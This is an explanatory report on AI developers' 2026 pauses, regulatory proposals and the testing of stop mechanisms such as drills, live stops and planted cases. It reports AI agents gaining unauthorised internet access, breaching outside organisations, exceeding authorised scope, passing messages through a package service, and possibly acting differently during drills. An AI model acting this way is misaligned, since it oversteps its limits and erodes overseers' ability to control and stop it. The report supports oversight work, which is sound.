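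In a discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, one critic doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice, but argued that the board has more freedom than people assume. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the critic argued, its directors could fire the chief executive for the public good, even at great cost to shareholders, and win in court if they had used a reasonable process. That freedom will matter more now that Anthropic has public shareholders, following its Nasdaq listing on 19 November 2026.

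Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The framework names several possible councils but does not specify which has the final say if they disagree.

Employees who object have some protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its 2025 version, let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, forbids large developers to retaliate against employees responsible for critical safety risks who report a serious danger, and requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. These rules protect people who report a problem, but an engineer who halts an expensive run on a mistaken suspicion would also need the protection for false stops that the hospital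 protocol gives.

An employee whose objection fails can also resign publicly, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic in September 2026. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* credits his resignation with helping to bring safety concerns into the mainstream, but someone who has resigned can no longer stop anything inside the company.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

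Anthropic's original 2023 policy implied that it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans, and an appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps that structure.

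Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. Its capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, because tests could show that a model was near a threshold without showing whether it had passed. Governments had been slow to act. One company probably could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as protecting model weights against theft by a hostile state. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would determine how fast AI advanced.

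The first reason, that thresholds are ambiguous, is the weakest, because a company can act when it can no longer rule out a crossing, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. The argument about competitors is stronger, because a developer that stops for a year while its rivals continue may achieve little beyond removing itself and its safety research from the frontier.

Critics reply that such a company contributes to the race it describes. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier to spread good practices also induces others to race. A commitment that lapses when a competitor is close also gives the least protection when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. It is not a red line in the strict sense, because it depends on what other companies do.

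Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still promises to stop in one case, writing in November that he believes AI can be built safely but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Zvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or why Anthropic would notice if it could not.

### The stops of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work in 2026, although neither was acting on an outsider's order.

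| What the company stopped | Trigger | What ended the stop, or will end it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy, and its largest planned training run | The attack on Hugging Face | The first pause lasted two weeks, and the largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training gained unauthorised internet access | OpenAI resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet |
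| OpenAI, September: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI shelved the release |
| Anthropic, August: higher-risk training environments and external cyber evaluations | Its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations | Anthropic paused the environments for several weeks |
| Anthropic, November: pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model | No incident; the company wanted better security and alignment | January 2027 at the earliest, if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |
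| Anthropic, November: general release of new frontier models | It needed to get better at detecting misuse | When detection improves enough |

Public accounts identify the companies but rarely the people who gave the orders. In OpenAI's essay on human control, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write only that "we paused" in September, "at a real competitive cost". Amodei also presents Anthropic's delay as the company's decision. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether an advisory group pressed for a stop, anyone opposed it, or either board had to intervene.

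A stop can also block one model's release without halting work on its successors. The Wall Street Journal reported the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, but the perplexity figures that OpenAI published in November included a GPT-6.2 and a still later internal model, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Anthropic announced its latest measures on 30 November in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that pretraining of its next model will start at least six weeks late, in January instead of November, and that Anthropic will wait longer if safety progress falls short. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that small-scale research continues. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety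 and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It also now requires its most sensitive models to be trained and run on tightly restricted computing clusters.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had recently estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier. If so, six weeks now brings about as much progress as three months did then.

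Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more sceptical. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. But there is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, so investors did not seem to treat the delay as a serious loss. However, an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy.

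Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable, but security and safety work is exempt. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement, and to give researchers time to study a new model before using it to help design the next one.

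How much the wait slows development depends on how quickly the company produces new generations of models. If it trained a new frontier model every 120 days and immediately used each one to develop the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would lengthen it by at most 50 to 75%. The real slowdown would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. Another weakness, as Tech Trenches points out, is that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work.

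### The proposals of November 2026

Amodei asks Congress to apply five principles to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Developers must assess risks when they start to train a new frontier model and when they begin to use it internally, as well as before general release. They must also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, must test and audit the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities can block its release, internal use or training under a clear procedure.
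3. Developers must admit independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's.
4. Developers must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency can extend the wait.
5. The authorities can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given capability level without meeting the matching standards of safety and security.

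He would make federal law a minimum and let states be stricter in most areas. More importantly, an outside body could stop training and internal use, where most of the year's incidents began.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common perplexity limit on 22 November. Developers could exceed it once they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the plan does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it.

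Besides using different test data, developers split text into pieces called tokens differently, which also distorts comparisons. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 1,040 units. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If the other divides it into 1,600, its log-perplexity is 0.65, so it would break a minimum limit of 0.70 even though it predicts no better. Measuring the error per character would remove this difference, but developers would still have to test on the same text.

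A more serious problem is that perplexity does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. According to Zvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Nearly all the improvement between them came from reasoning and other later training. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's value in 2023 would have allowed most of that progress, so developers would need other tests as well, as Pachocki proposes.

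In an essay published the same day as Amodei's, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the first test would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it. They also complain that OpenAI has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

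Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says OpenAI and Anthropic differ mainly over who decides. OpenAI relies on agreement among laboratories and gives governments no specific role, while Anthropic wants legislation. Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, so the proposals could work together, with developers agreeing on the measurement and a regulator enforcing the limit. Without a regulator, nobody would verify compliance with the OpenAI proposal, and a company that broke the agreement would face no consequence. The proposal would reassure a cautious developer only if competitors chose to comply.

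### Objections to a slowdown

Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown Amodei first called for in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On this view, a country that slows down hands the advantage to its rivals. Amodei partly agrees. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he thinks the American lead over China, which he puts at rarely more than six to twelve months, leaves room for precautions. Any delay would have to fit within that lead unless China slowed down too. Cooperation will be difficult, since China's *Global Times* called the September proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

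Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. Such delays show that companies can act without a common rule, but they don't resolve OpenAI's complaint that a company that stops is at a disadvantage while its competitors carry on. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed with Amodei's approach as early as June 2025, arguing that developers who want AI to be safe should build it in the open. Openness lets more people find faults, but a developer can't recall published weights if one of those faults proves dangerous.

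Another objection is that Amodei's plan makes the regulator a single point of failure. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) attributes this view to Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. Le Pogam argues that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never addresses how to align the officials who could shut it off. He also expects that rules only large laboratories can afford to follow would let incumbents keep newcomers out.

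The first half of this objection is hard to dismiss after the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing contract terms. Officials who could block any model might use that power to punish a company or force it to remove a safeguard. A law could reduce this risk by requiring written reasons, setting deadlines and allowing quick court appeals. The second half depends on which developers the rules cover. In June Anthropic proposed limiting them to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Few newcomers would meet those conditions.

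### Who can order a stop from outside

The European Commission has the most direct legal power over general-purpose models. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first open a dialogue with the provider and make the provider's commitments binding. The power to restrict or withdraw concerns supply on the EU market, so it would not obviously let the Commission halt a training run in California or stop a company from using an unreleased model internally.

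The other outside arrangements vary in what they allow people to see and stop.

| Arrangement | Access to the developer | Power to order a stop | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can request documents and evaluate models | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market | Binding |
| White House accord | External auditors | None | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Work inside the company | None | Voluntary company commitment |
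| Anthropic's proposed US agency | Mandatory testing and audits | Could block release, internal use or training | Proposal only |

Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord on 29 September. It commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. Trump said the companies would "self-police", the Associated Press reported. An auditor's findings can still help a board or an insurer to act. According to Scripps News, Amodei's November proposals go further by covering models that developers use only internally and requiring government or third-party testing.

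Embedded evaluators are independent people whom a developer admits to check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this in September and OpenAI followed. METR's study of Anthropic's pace, for which researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, shows what such access can produce. Zvi considers the commitment excellent but reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Even full access would not let an evaluator halt a run. Evaluators can warn management or, if their agreement with the company allows it, publish what they find.

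In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared his June proposal to the US Federal Aviation Administration's requirement that aircraft pass inspection before they enter service. A regulator could require a licence, so that developers must wait for its approval, or it could have a power to block, so that developers may proceed unless it intervenes. If the regulator is overworked, a licence requirement delays models, whereas a power to block lets them through. A licence is therefore better for red lines whose crossing could not be reversed, while a power to block is less burdensome for ordinary models. Amodei's waiting period falls between the two, since the regulator has up to 90 days to examine a model but does not have to approve each one.

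In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed international inspections, testing and possible restrictions on deployment, according to Business Standard. They ask for less from governments in their latest essay.

### What states have agreed

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders from 18 other countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission joined them. The signatories ask companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability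 threshold. The signatories did not define the thresholds, and neither the United States nor China originally signed.

Two days later the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from frontier AI, including loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States did reach a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents that month. A channel for reporting incidents could help both governments respond, but it does not give either the authority to halt the other's models.

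France promoted a separate text, the Paris Call for AI Security. By the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). President Macron argued that companies should have to accept its principles to enter markets. This would give the text some force without a treaty if enough large markets applied the condition.

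Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, who hosted the summit with the UN, wanted a similar condition for individual purchases. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a developer's models in an emergency, she agreed, saying it "has to be a condition of the sale". This is technically simple for a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the developer or the country's customers can close the connection. If customers have downloaded the weights, the government would have to find and switch off each copy. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, may struggle to obtain such a clause alone, though a group of small states might manage it.

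Mottley was also asked about a laboratory's agent hacking a Barbadian bank. Her switch would not stop an agent attacking from abroad, because it would turn off only Barbados's own access, which the agent does not depend on. Only the developer, or a government with power over the developer, could stop it. Mottley agreed that the laboratory should pay for the damage.

Governments are almost certain to miss the Global Call's deadline of the end of December 2026. At Bridgetown, Guterres asked member states only to "begin discussions" on a framework, and he leaves office when that deadline passes. His outline covers shared safety measures, testing, transparency and independent oversight, but does not list forbidden uses or behaviours. He separately repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons. Some red lines, such as the prohibitions in the EU AI Act, already bind particular states or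 markets, but no global agreement yet specifies which AI behaviours are forbidden or who could order a developer to stop.

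## How intervention protocols are tested

Authority to order a stop does not guarantee that anyone will use it in time or that the system will stop. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that when one of OpenAI's models got around its internet restrictions in September 2026, a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected and staff were unsure whether it should have. An organisation can find such faults before an incident by testing its protocol. The four main kinds of test detect different faults.

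| Test | At the hospital | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Pharmacists, the night manager and the software firm talk through a faulty update | Missing contacts, unclear authority, plans that conflict | Whether anyone would act in time |
| Unannounced drill | An opioid alert sounds at 3 a.m., and only the chief pharmacist knows it is false | Whether people notice, answer and use their authority | How they would handle a fault nobody thought to script |
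| Live stop | The duty pharmacist disconnects the working agent during a quiet hour | Whether the agent stops, the wards cope and the agent restarts safely | Whether anyone would have noticed a reason to stop it |
| Planted case | A fictitious order with a wrong dose appears among the real ones | How often overseers catch a known kind of fault | How often they would catch an unfamiliar one |

### Discussion exercises

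In a "tabletop" exercise, participants explain what they would do as a facilitator reveals a scenario. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the federal government's first such exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) describes the scenario, in which hackers got past a customised AI agent that defended an organisation's email system. The organisers kept some government participants out until the last of three modules, so the others had to work with newcomers in the middle of an incident. CISA used this exercise and a second one that September to write a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, which it published in January 2025.

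*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme scenario. RAND ran it four times as a two-hour game, each time with a new group of 10 to 16 players acting as members of the US National Security Council. The players first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's computer networks. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They wanted a plan for identifying compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down, and said the United States had neither the plan nor the means to carry it out.

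The exercise is good evidence that diagnosis could delay everything else, because the players could not choose a response until they knew who was attacking. It is weaker evidence about what the government could do, because the players gave opinions on a scenario RAND had written and never had to shut anything down. RAND has since repeated the method, and its *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. Its *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* summarises seven games about a foreign influence campaign, in which players again struggled to identify the attacker and choose a response in time for it to help.

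AI companies hold similar exercises. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, relaying an October 2026 Axios report, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". Such a discussion might reveal that two teams each expect the other to order the stop, but it would not test whether an alert wakes the person on call.

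One exercise is unlikely to find every fault. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) describes a national cyber exercise that mainly targeted the food and agriculture sector. Organisations kept finding points of failure as their plans matured, and had trouble linking their technical response to their business response. The hospital would have the same trouble if an engineer disconnected the agent without knowing that the wards had run out of paper order forms.

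### Unannounced drills

People tend to do better in a drill they expect. They reread the procedure that morning, the manager puts experienced staff on the rota, and everyone keeps a phone within reach. When the alarm sounds, nobody has to decide whether to take it seriously. An announced drill is useful for training and for checking that people can carry out the procedure at all, but its response times are best cases.

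A hospital experiment published in 1966, run like an unannounced drill, shows how far people's actions can differ from what they say they would do. The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had a man phone nurses on 22 wards, posing as a doctor they had never met. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug, although the label set a daily maximum of 10 milligrams and hospital policy prohibited such orders by phone. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, a harmless placebo, before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would refuse. If the hospital had tested its rule with a discussion exercise, it would have concluded that the rule worked.

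Other researchers repeated the 1966 experiment in 1977 with a familiar drug and let the nurses consult their colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose. A drill therefore has to reproduce the conditions that matter, such as a pharmacist working at night with nobody to ask. The 1966 nurses had not agreed to take part, which many hospitals would now consider unacceptable. A hospital can instead get its staff to agree in advance to drills during the year, without telling them the dates.

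A realistic drill can also set off a real emergency. On 9 November 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario was mistakenly sent outside the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, and American air-defence aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. The article recommends labelling exercise data in a way that persists as the data passes between systems, and giving exercise accounts permissions that expire. At the hospital, the dispensing system would recognise a fictitious order by a hidden code and never release the drug, while the pharmacist and the agent would see an ordinary order.

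Testers also need to agree beforehand on what they may touch and when they must call off the drill, an agreement that cybersecurity testers call the rules of engagement. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that people who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses should adopt the practice. They cite a review in which none of the 99 papers on testing AI systems reported such a planning stage, whereas papers on testing ordinary computer systems did. Their subject is attacks on systems, but drills that test people need the same agreement because the responders do not know that the emergency is false.

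### Live stops

An organisation can find out whether it can stop an AI agent only by trying to stop one. The Homeland Security News Wire opinion article *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill" in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that the agent is inactive and can no longer reach any system. The article argues for running the drill on teams of agents, because testing agents one at a time can miss what they do together. Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that, in security, components that are safe separately may be unsafe in combination.

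Developers have published little evidence from such tests. OpenAI's *Control Room* makes the most specific claim, that stopping a job takes at most 35 seconds. The delay arises because the software that runs the models briefly stores recent authorisations instead of checking every request afresh. This limit follows from the design, and a test would have to confirm it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not released independent results under different operating conditions, the number of jobs it has stopped, or the number it stopped because of a false alert.

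The Insider reports that OpenAI continually checks whether anyone is running models outside the system. This check covers one way the stop could fail. Outsiders would learn more if the company also published how many live stops it had tried, on which models and under what load, and how long the slowest one took.

Stopping an agent may not stop actions it has already started. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* describes an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Halting the agent does not cancel the payment, so somebody has to check whether it is still pending. The article also cites August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines running their models. A live test should therefore isolate the agent as well as pause it.

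The hospital could run its test at a quiet hour with extra staff on duty. The pharmacist would disconnect the agent, and her colleagues would count the orders that still reach the pharmacy and time how long urgent medicines take when ordered on paper. They would then restart the agent and look for lost or duplicated orders. The test would disrupt the hospital for an hour, but it would measure the harm of a false stop, which the hospital could otherwise only guess. If the wards cope well, the hospital can justify stopping the agent on weaker evidence.

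### Planted cases

Airports use planted cases to check whether baggage screeners are paying attention. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who flags the bag sees a message that the threat was artificial, and one who doesn't is shown what they missed. The employer also gets a record of how many planted threats each screener catches.

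Planted threats also help by making targets less rare, but their timing may matter. In a 2007 follow-up to their visual search experiments, Wolfe and his colleagues gave volunteers short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback. The volunteers then searched more carefully during long stretches when targets were rare. This suggests that occasional concentrated practice might work better than a few planted cases scattered through a shift, though a hospital would have to test that on its own approval screen.

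High scores on planted images do not show that the whole checkpoint works. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The investigators knew more about checkpoints than most passengers do, but one of the failures happened during a pat-down, which planted images do not test. The investigator had set off an alarm, and the screener who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

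Anthropic's study of dangerous commands in Claude Code used planted cases to test people who supervise an AI agent. OpenAI used a similar method to test an automated monitor it introduced in July 2026, replaying a small set of situations from its internal use in which a model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every miss to be of low severity. Replaying real cases avoids unconvincing fakes, but engineers who have studied those cases may build a monitor that works particularly well on them. A fairer test would include cases the engineers have not seen.

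Overseers can also learn to recognise fakes. If every fictitious order has a dose exactly ten times too high, pharmacists will look for that and perhaps miss a dose that is only double the correct one. The hospital should vary the errors and base some on real mistakes, including the smudged "2" that the model read as "20".

### What to measure

All four tests can give false reassurance unless someone decides beforehand what to record. The most useful measures are those that the protocol's time limits and duties depend on.

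| Measure | How the hospital takes it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the moment the agent sends the faulty order until a pharmacist acknowledges the alert | Starting the clock at the alert hides a slow detector |
| Time to stop | From the acknowledgement until the agent's last order reaches the pharmacy | Stopping the clock when somebody presses the button ignores orders already on their way |
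| Planted cases caught | The share of fictitious faulty orders that pharmacists reject | Easy fakes raise the score |
| False stops | The number of sound orders that pharmacists or the system hold back each week | A very low number may mean that staff are afraid to stop anything |
| Whether the deputy answered | In some drills the duty pharmacist deliberately ignores the alert | The deputy may have heard about the drill |
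| Whether the agent restarted safely | Lost or duplicated orders, and whether the saved evidence survived | A restart at a quiet hour may not resemble one at eight in the morning |

The share of planted cases caught means little without the number of false stops, because a pharmacist who rejected every order would catch every planted one. For response times, the slowest result matters more than the average. The hospital's protocol requires an answer within ten minutes. If somebody answers within three minutes in 18 of 20 drills and after twelve minutes in the other two, the median is well under the limit even though the protocol failed in 10% of the drills.

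### How many drills are enough

If the protocol fails in a fraction p of alarms and every drill resembles a real alarm, the chance that n drills in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, n drills in a row would succeed less than one time in 20. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

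| Drills without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Approximation 3/n | Time needed at one drill a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 25% | 1 year |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 1 year 8 months |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 5 years |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 25 years |

If a hospital runs 20 drills without a failure, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that its protocol fails less than about 14% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 drills without a failure, and few organisations could hold that many before the system had changed substantially. If one of the 20 drills fails, the upper bound rises to about 22%. The organisation can fix the fault and start counting again, but it then has only the new drills as evidence.

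The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent. Twenty drills on Tuesday mornings with the same pharmacist are weak evidence about Sunday nights. Similarly, a simple program that holds one morphine order will hold an identical one every time, so testers have to vary the drug, the dose and the format of the note instead of repeating the same test.

Software can be tested on far more varied cases than people can. The hospital could send 3,000 different orders through a copy of its dispensing system overnight. If the system held every unapproved opioid, and the test orders resembled real ones, the upper bound on the failure rate for that part of the protocol would be about 0.1%. No hospital could run 3,000 drills on its night staff. This is another reason to make the first stop automatic for the most serious red lines, since nobody can collect enough evidence that a person will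 stop the system 99 times out of 100.

Planted cases also give limited information about individuals. If the hospital plants 60 faulty orders a month among ten pharmacists, each sees about six. A pharmacist who catches all six could still be missing up to 39% of such orders. The hospital can use the pooled results to judge whether its screen and workload are adequate, but ranking or disciplining pharmacists based on six cases each would be unfair.

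Drills are much better at finding common faults than at proving that rare ones do not exist. If the deputy's phone has no signal on 30% of nights, five drills that call the deputy on random nights have an 83% chance of exposing the problem (1 − 0.7⁵). A small organisation that can run only five drills a year should still run them.

### Plans that exist only on paper

In December 2025, a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law, brought together 36 experts from 12 countries in London to discuss serious AI incidents. They included staff of leading AI companies, national AI safety institutes, the OECD and UNESCO. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports their conclusion that "response capacity exists on paper only". Many organisations have incident response plans but have not tested them. Their staff may never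 have trained on the procedures, or may have trained so long ago that they have forgotten the procedures or changes in technology have made them outdated. The organisations may also not know which other teams they would depend on.

The evidence for this finding comes from the discussion itself. The Future Society's staff analysed anonymised transcripts with the help of a software platform and reported ideas that gathered notable support, without claiming a consensus. They did not survey companies or count drills, and the session's rules prevent outsiders from knowing whether a given remark came from someone who had seen a company's plans. The finding is best read as a warning from informed people. It fits what RAND's players said about the US government, and OpenAI's failed automatic stop nine months later shows that even a company with extensive monitoring can have the problem. Leading developers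 have probably improved since the session, so the finding may now apply more to the many organisations that deploy AI than to the few that build the most capable models.

The Future Society recommends that major developers and deployers demonstrate their response capacity before they release a high-risk system. Regulators would convene exercises involving several organisations, and boards would take formal responsibility for preparedness. The session's record also includes an objection that such requirements, imposed before any harm occurs, can be burdensome and speculative. Drills answer part of this objection because they produce evidence of an organisation's weaknesses at a cost it can measure.

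### Who should run the tests and see the results

The people responsible for a protocol should not write the test scenario and grade the result. At the hospital, a pharmacist from another hospital would be a better examiner than the chief pharmacist, who set the triggers, or the software firm, which wants to keep its customer. Regulators in older industries have developed several versions of this arrangement.

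The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires every nuclear power plant to hold a major emergency exercise every two years. The operator writes the scenario and must submit it to the Commission at least 60 days beforehand. Staff know the date but should not know what will go wrong, and the rules forbid scenarios so predictable that staff can rehearse their answers. Commission inspectors evaluate the plant's response, while the Federal Emergency Management Agency evaluates state and local authorities. The Federal Aviation Administration requires large airports to stage a full-scale emergency exercise at least every three years, and to review their emergency plans annually with the fire, police and medical services that would respond.

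EU financial regulation comes closest to requiring an unannounced drill. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, financial firms selected by the authorities must undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. Only a small team inside the firm knows about the test. A firm that uses its own staff as testers must bring in outsiders for every third test, and the largest banks must always use outsiders. The firm then sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing them, but does not have to publish either.

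The full results of AI tests should go only to a regulator and to any customer that relies on the same safeguard, because a detailed account of how to get past a developer's monitoring would help attackers. The public could still see how many tests the developer ran, how many it failed and how long the slowest stop took. Employees should be able to report mistakes made in a drill without fear for their jobs, or they will hide them and the organisation will learn little from the drill.

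Most countries still have no body that could play the regulator's part for AI. The Future Society notes that the AI safety institutes have the expertise but no enforcement powers, and that companies might stop giving the institutes voluntary access if they gained such powers. Regulators with enforcement powers often lack the expertise. One solution is for an institute to design and observe the tests while a regulator requires them and receives the results. California may move in this direction. According to Gulf News, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order in 2026 asking experts to recommend emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks that the shutoffs work.

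The comparison with nuclear plants and airports fails in two important respects. A reactor stays much the same between exercises, but a developer may replace a model several times a year, and testers learn less about the new version from drills on the old one. The hospital should therefore repeat its live stop after every major update, however recently it last ran one. An AI agent, unlike a reactor, might also recognise a drill and behave differently, so a real stop could be harder than the test suggested. Testers can reduce this risk by running live stops on agents doing real work, with no sign in the agents' instructions or data that a stop is coming.

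In other respects AI is easier to test than a nuclear reactor. A developer can copy an agent into an isolated environment, give it a fault and stop it hundreds of times, whereas nobody can melt down a reactor to see how its operators react. It is therefore reasonable to expect far more evidence about an AI system's stop mechanism than regulators expect about a reactor's emergency plan. But the people who decide whether to use the mechanism can take part in only a few realistic drills a year, as at a nuclear plant.

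## How long it took to notice, stop and report the incidents of 2026

Real incidents test people in ways that no drill can fully reproduce. Several times in 2026, AI agents in testing or training reached other organisations' systems. The best documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and a group of outside investigators each published a detailed account.

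### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents ran without some of their usual safeguards so that the test would measure their full ability. They worked in isolated environments without direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes agents using this service from May to leave one another messages, and later to reach the internet. OpenAI's staff or monitors noticed something wrong three times before the breach.

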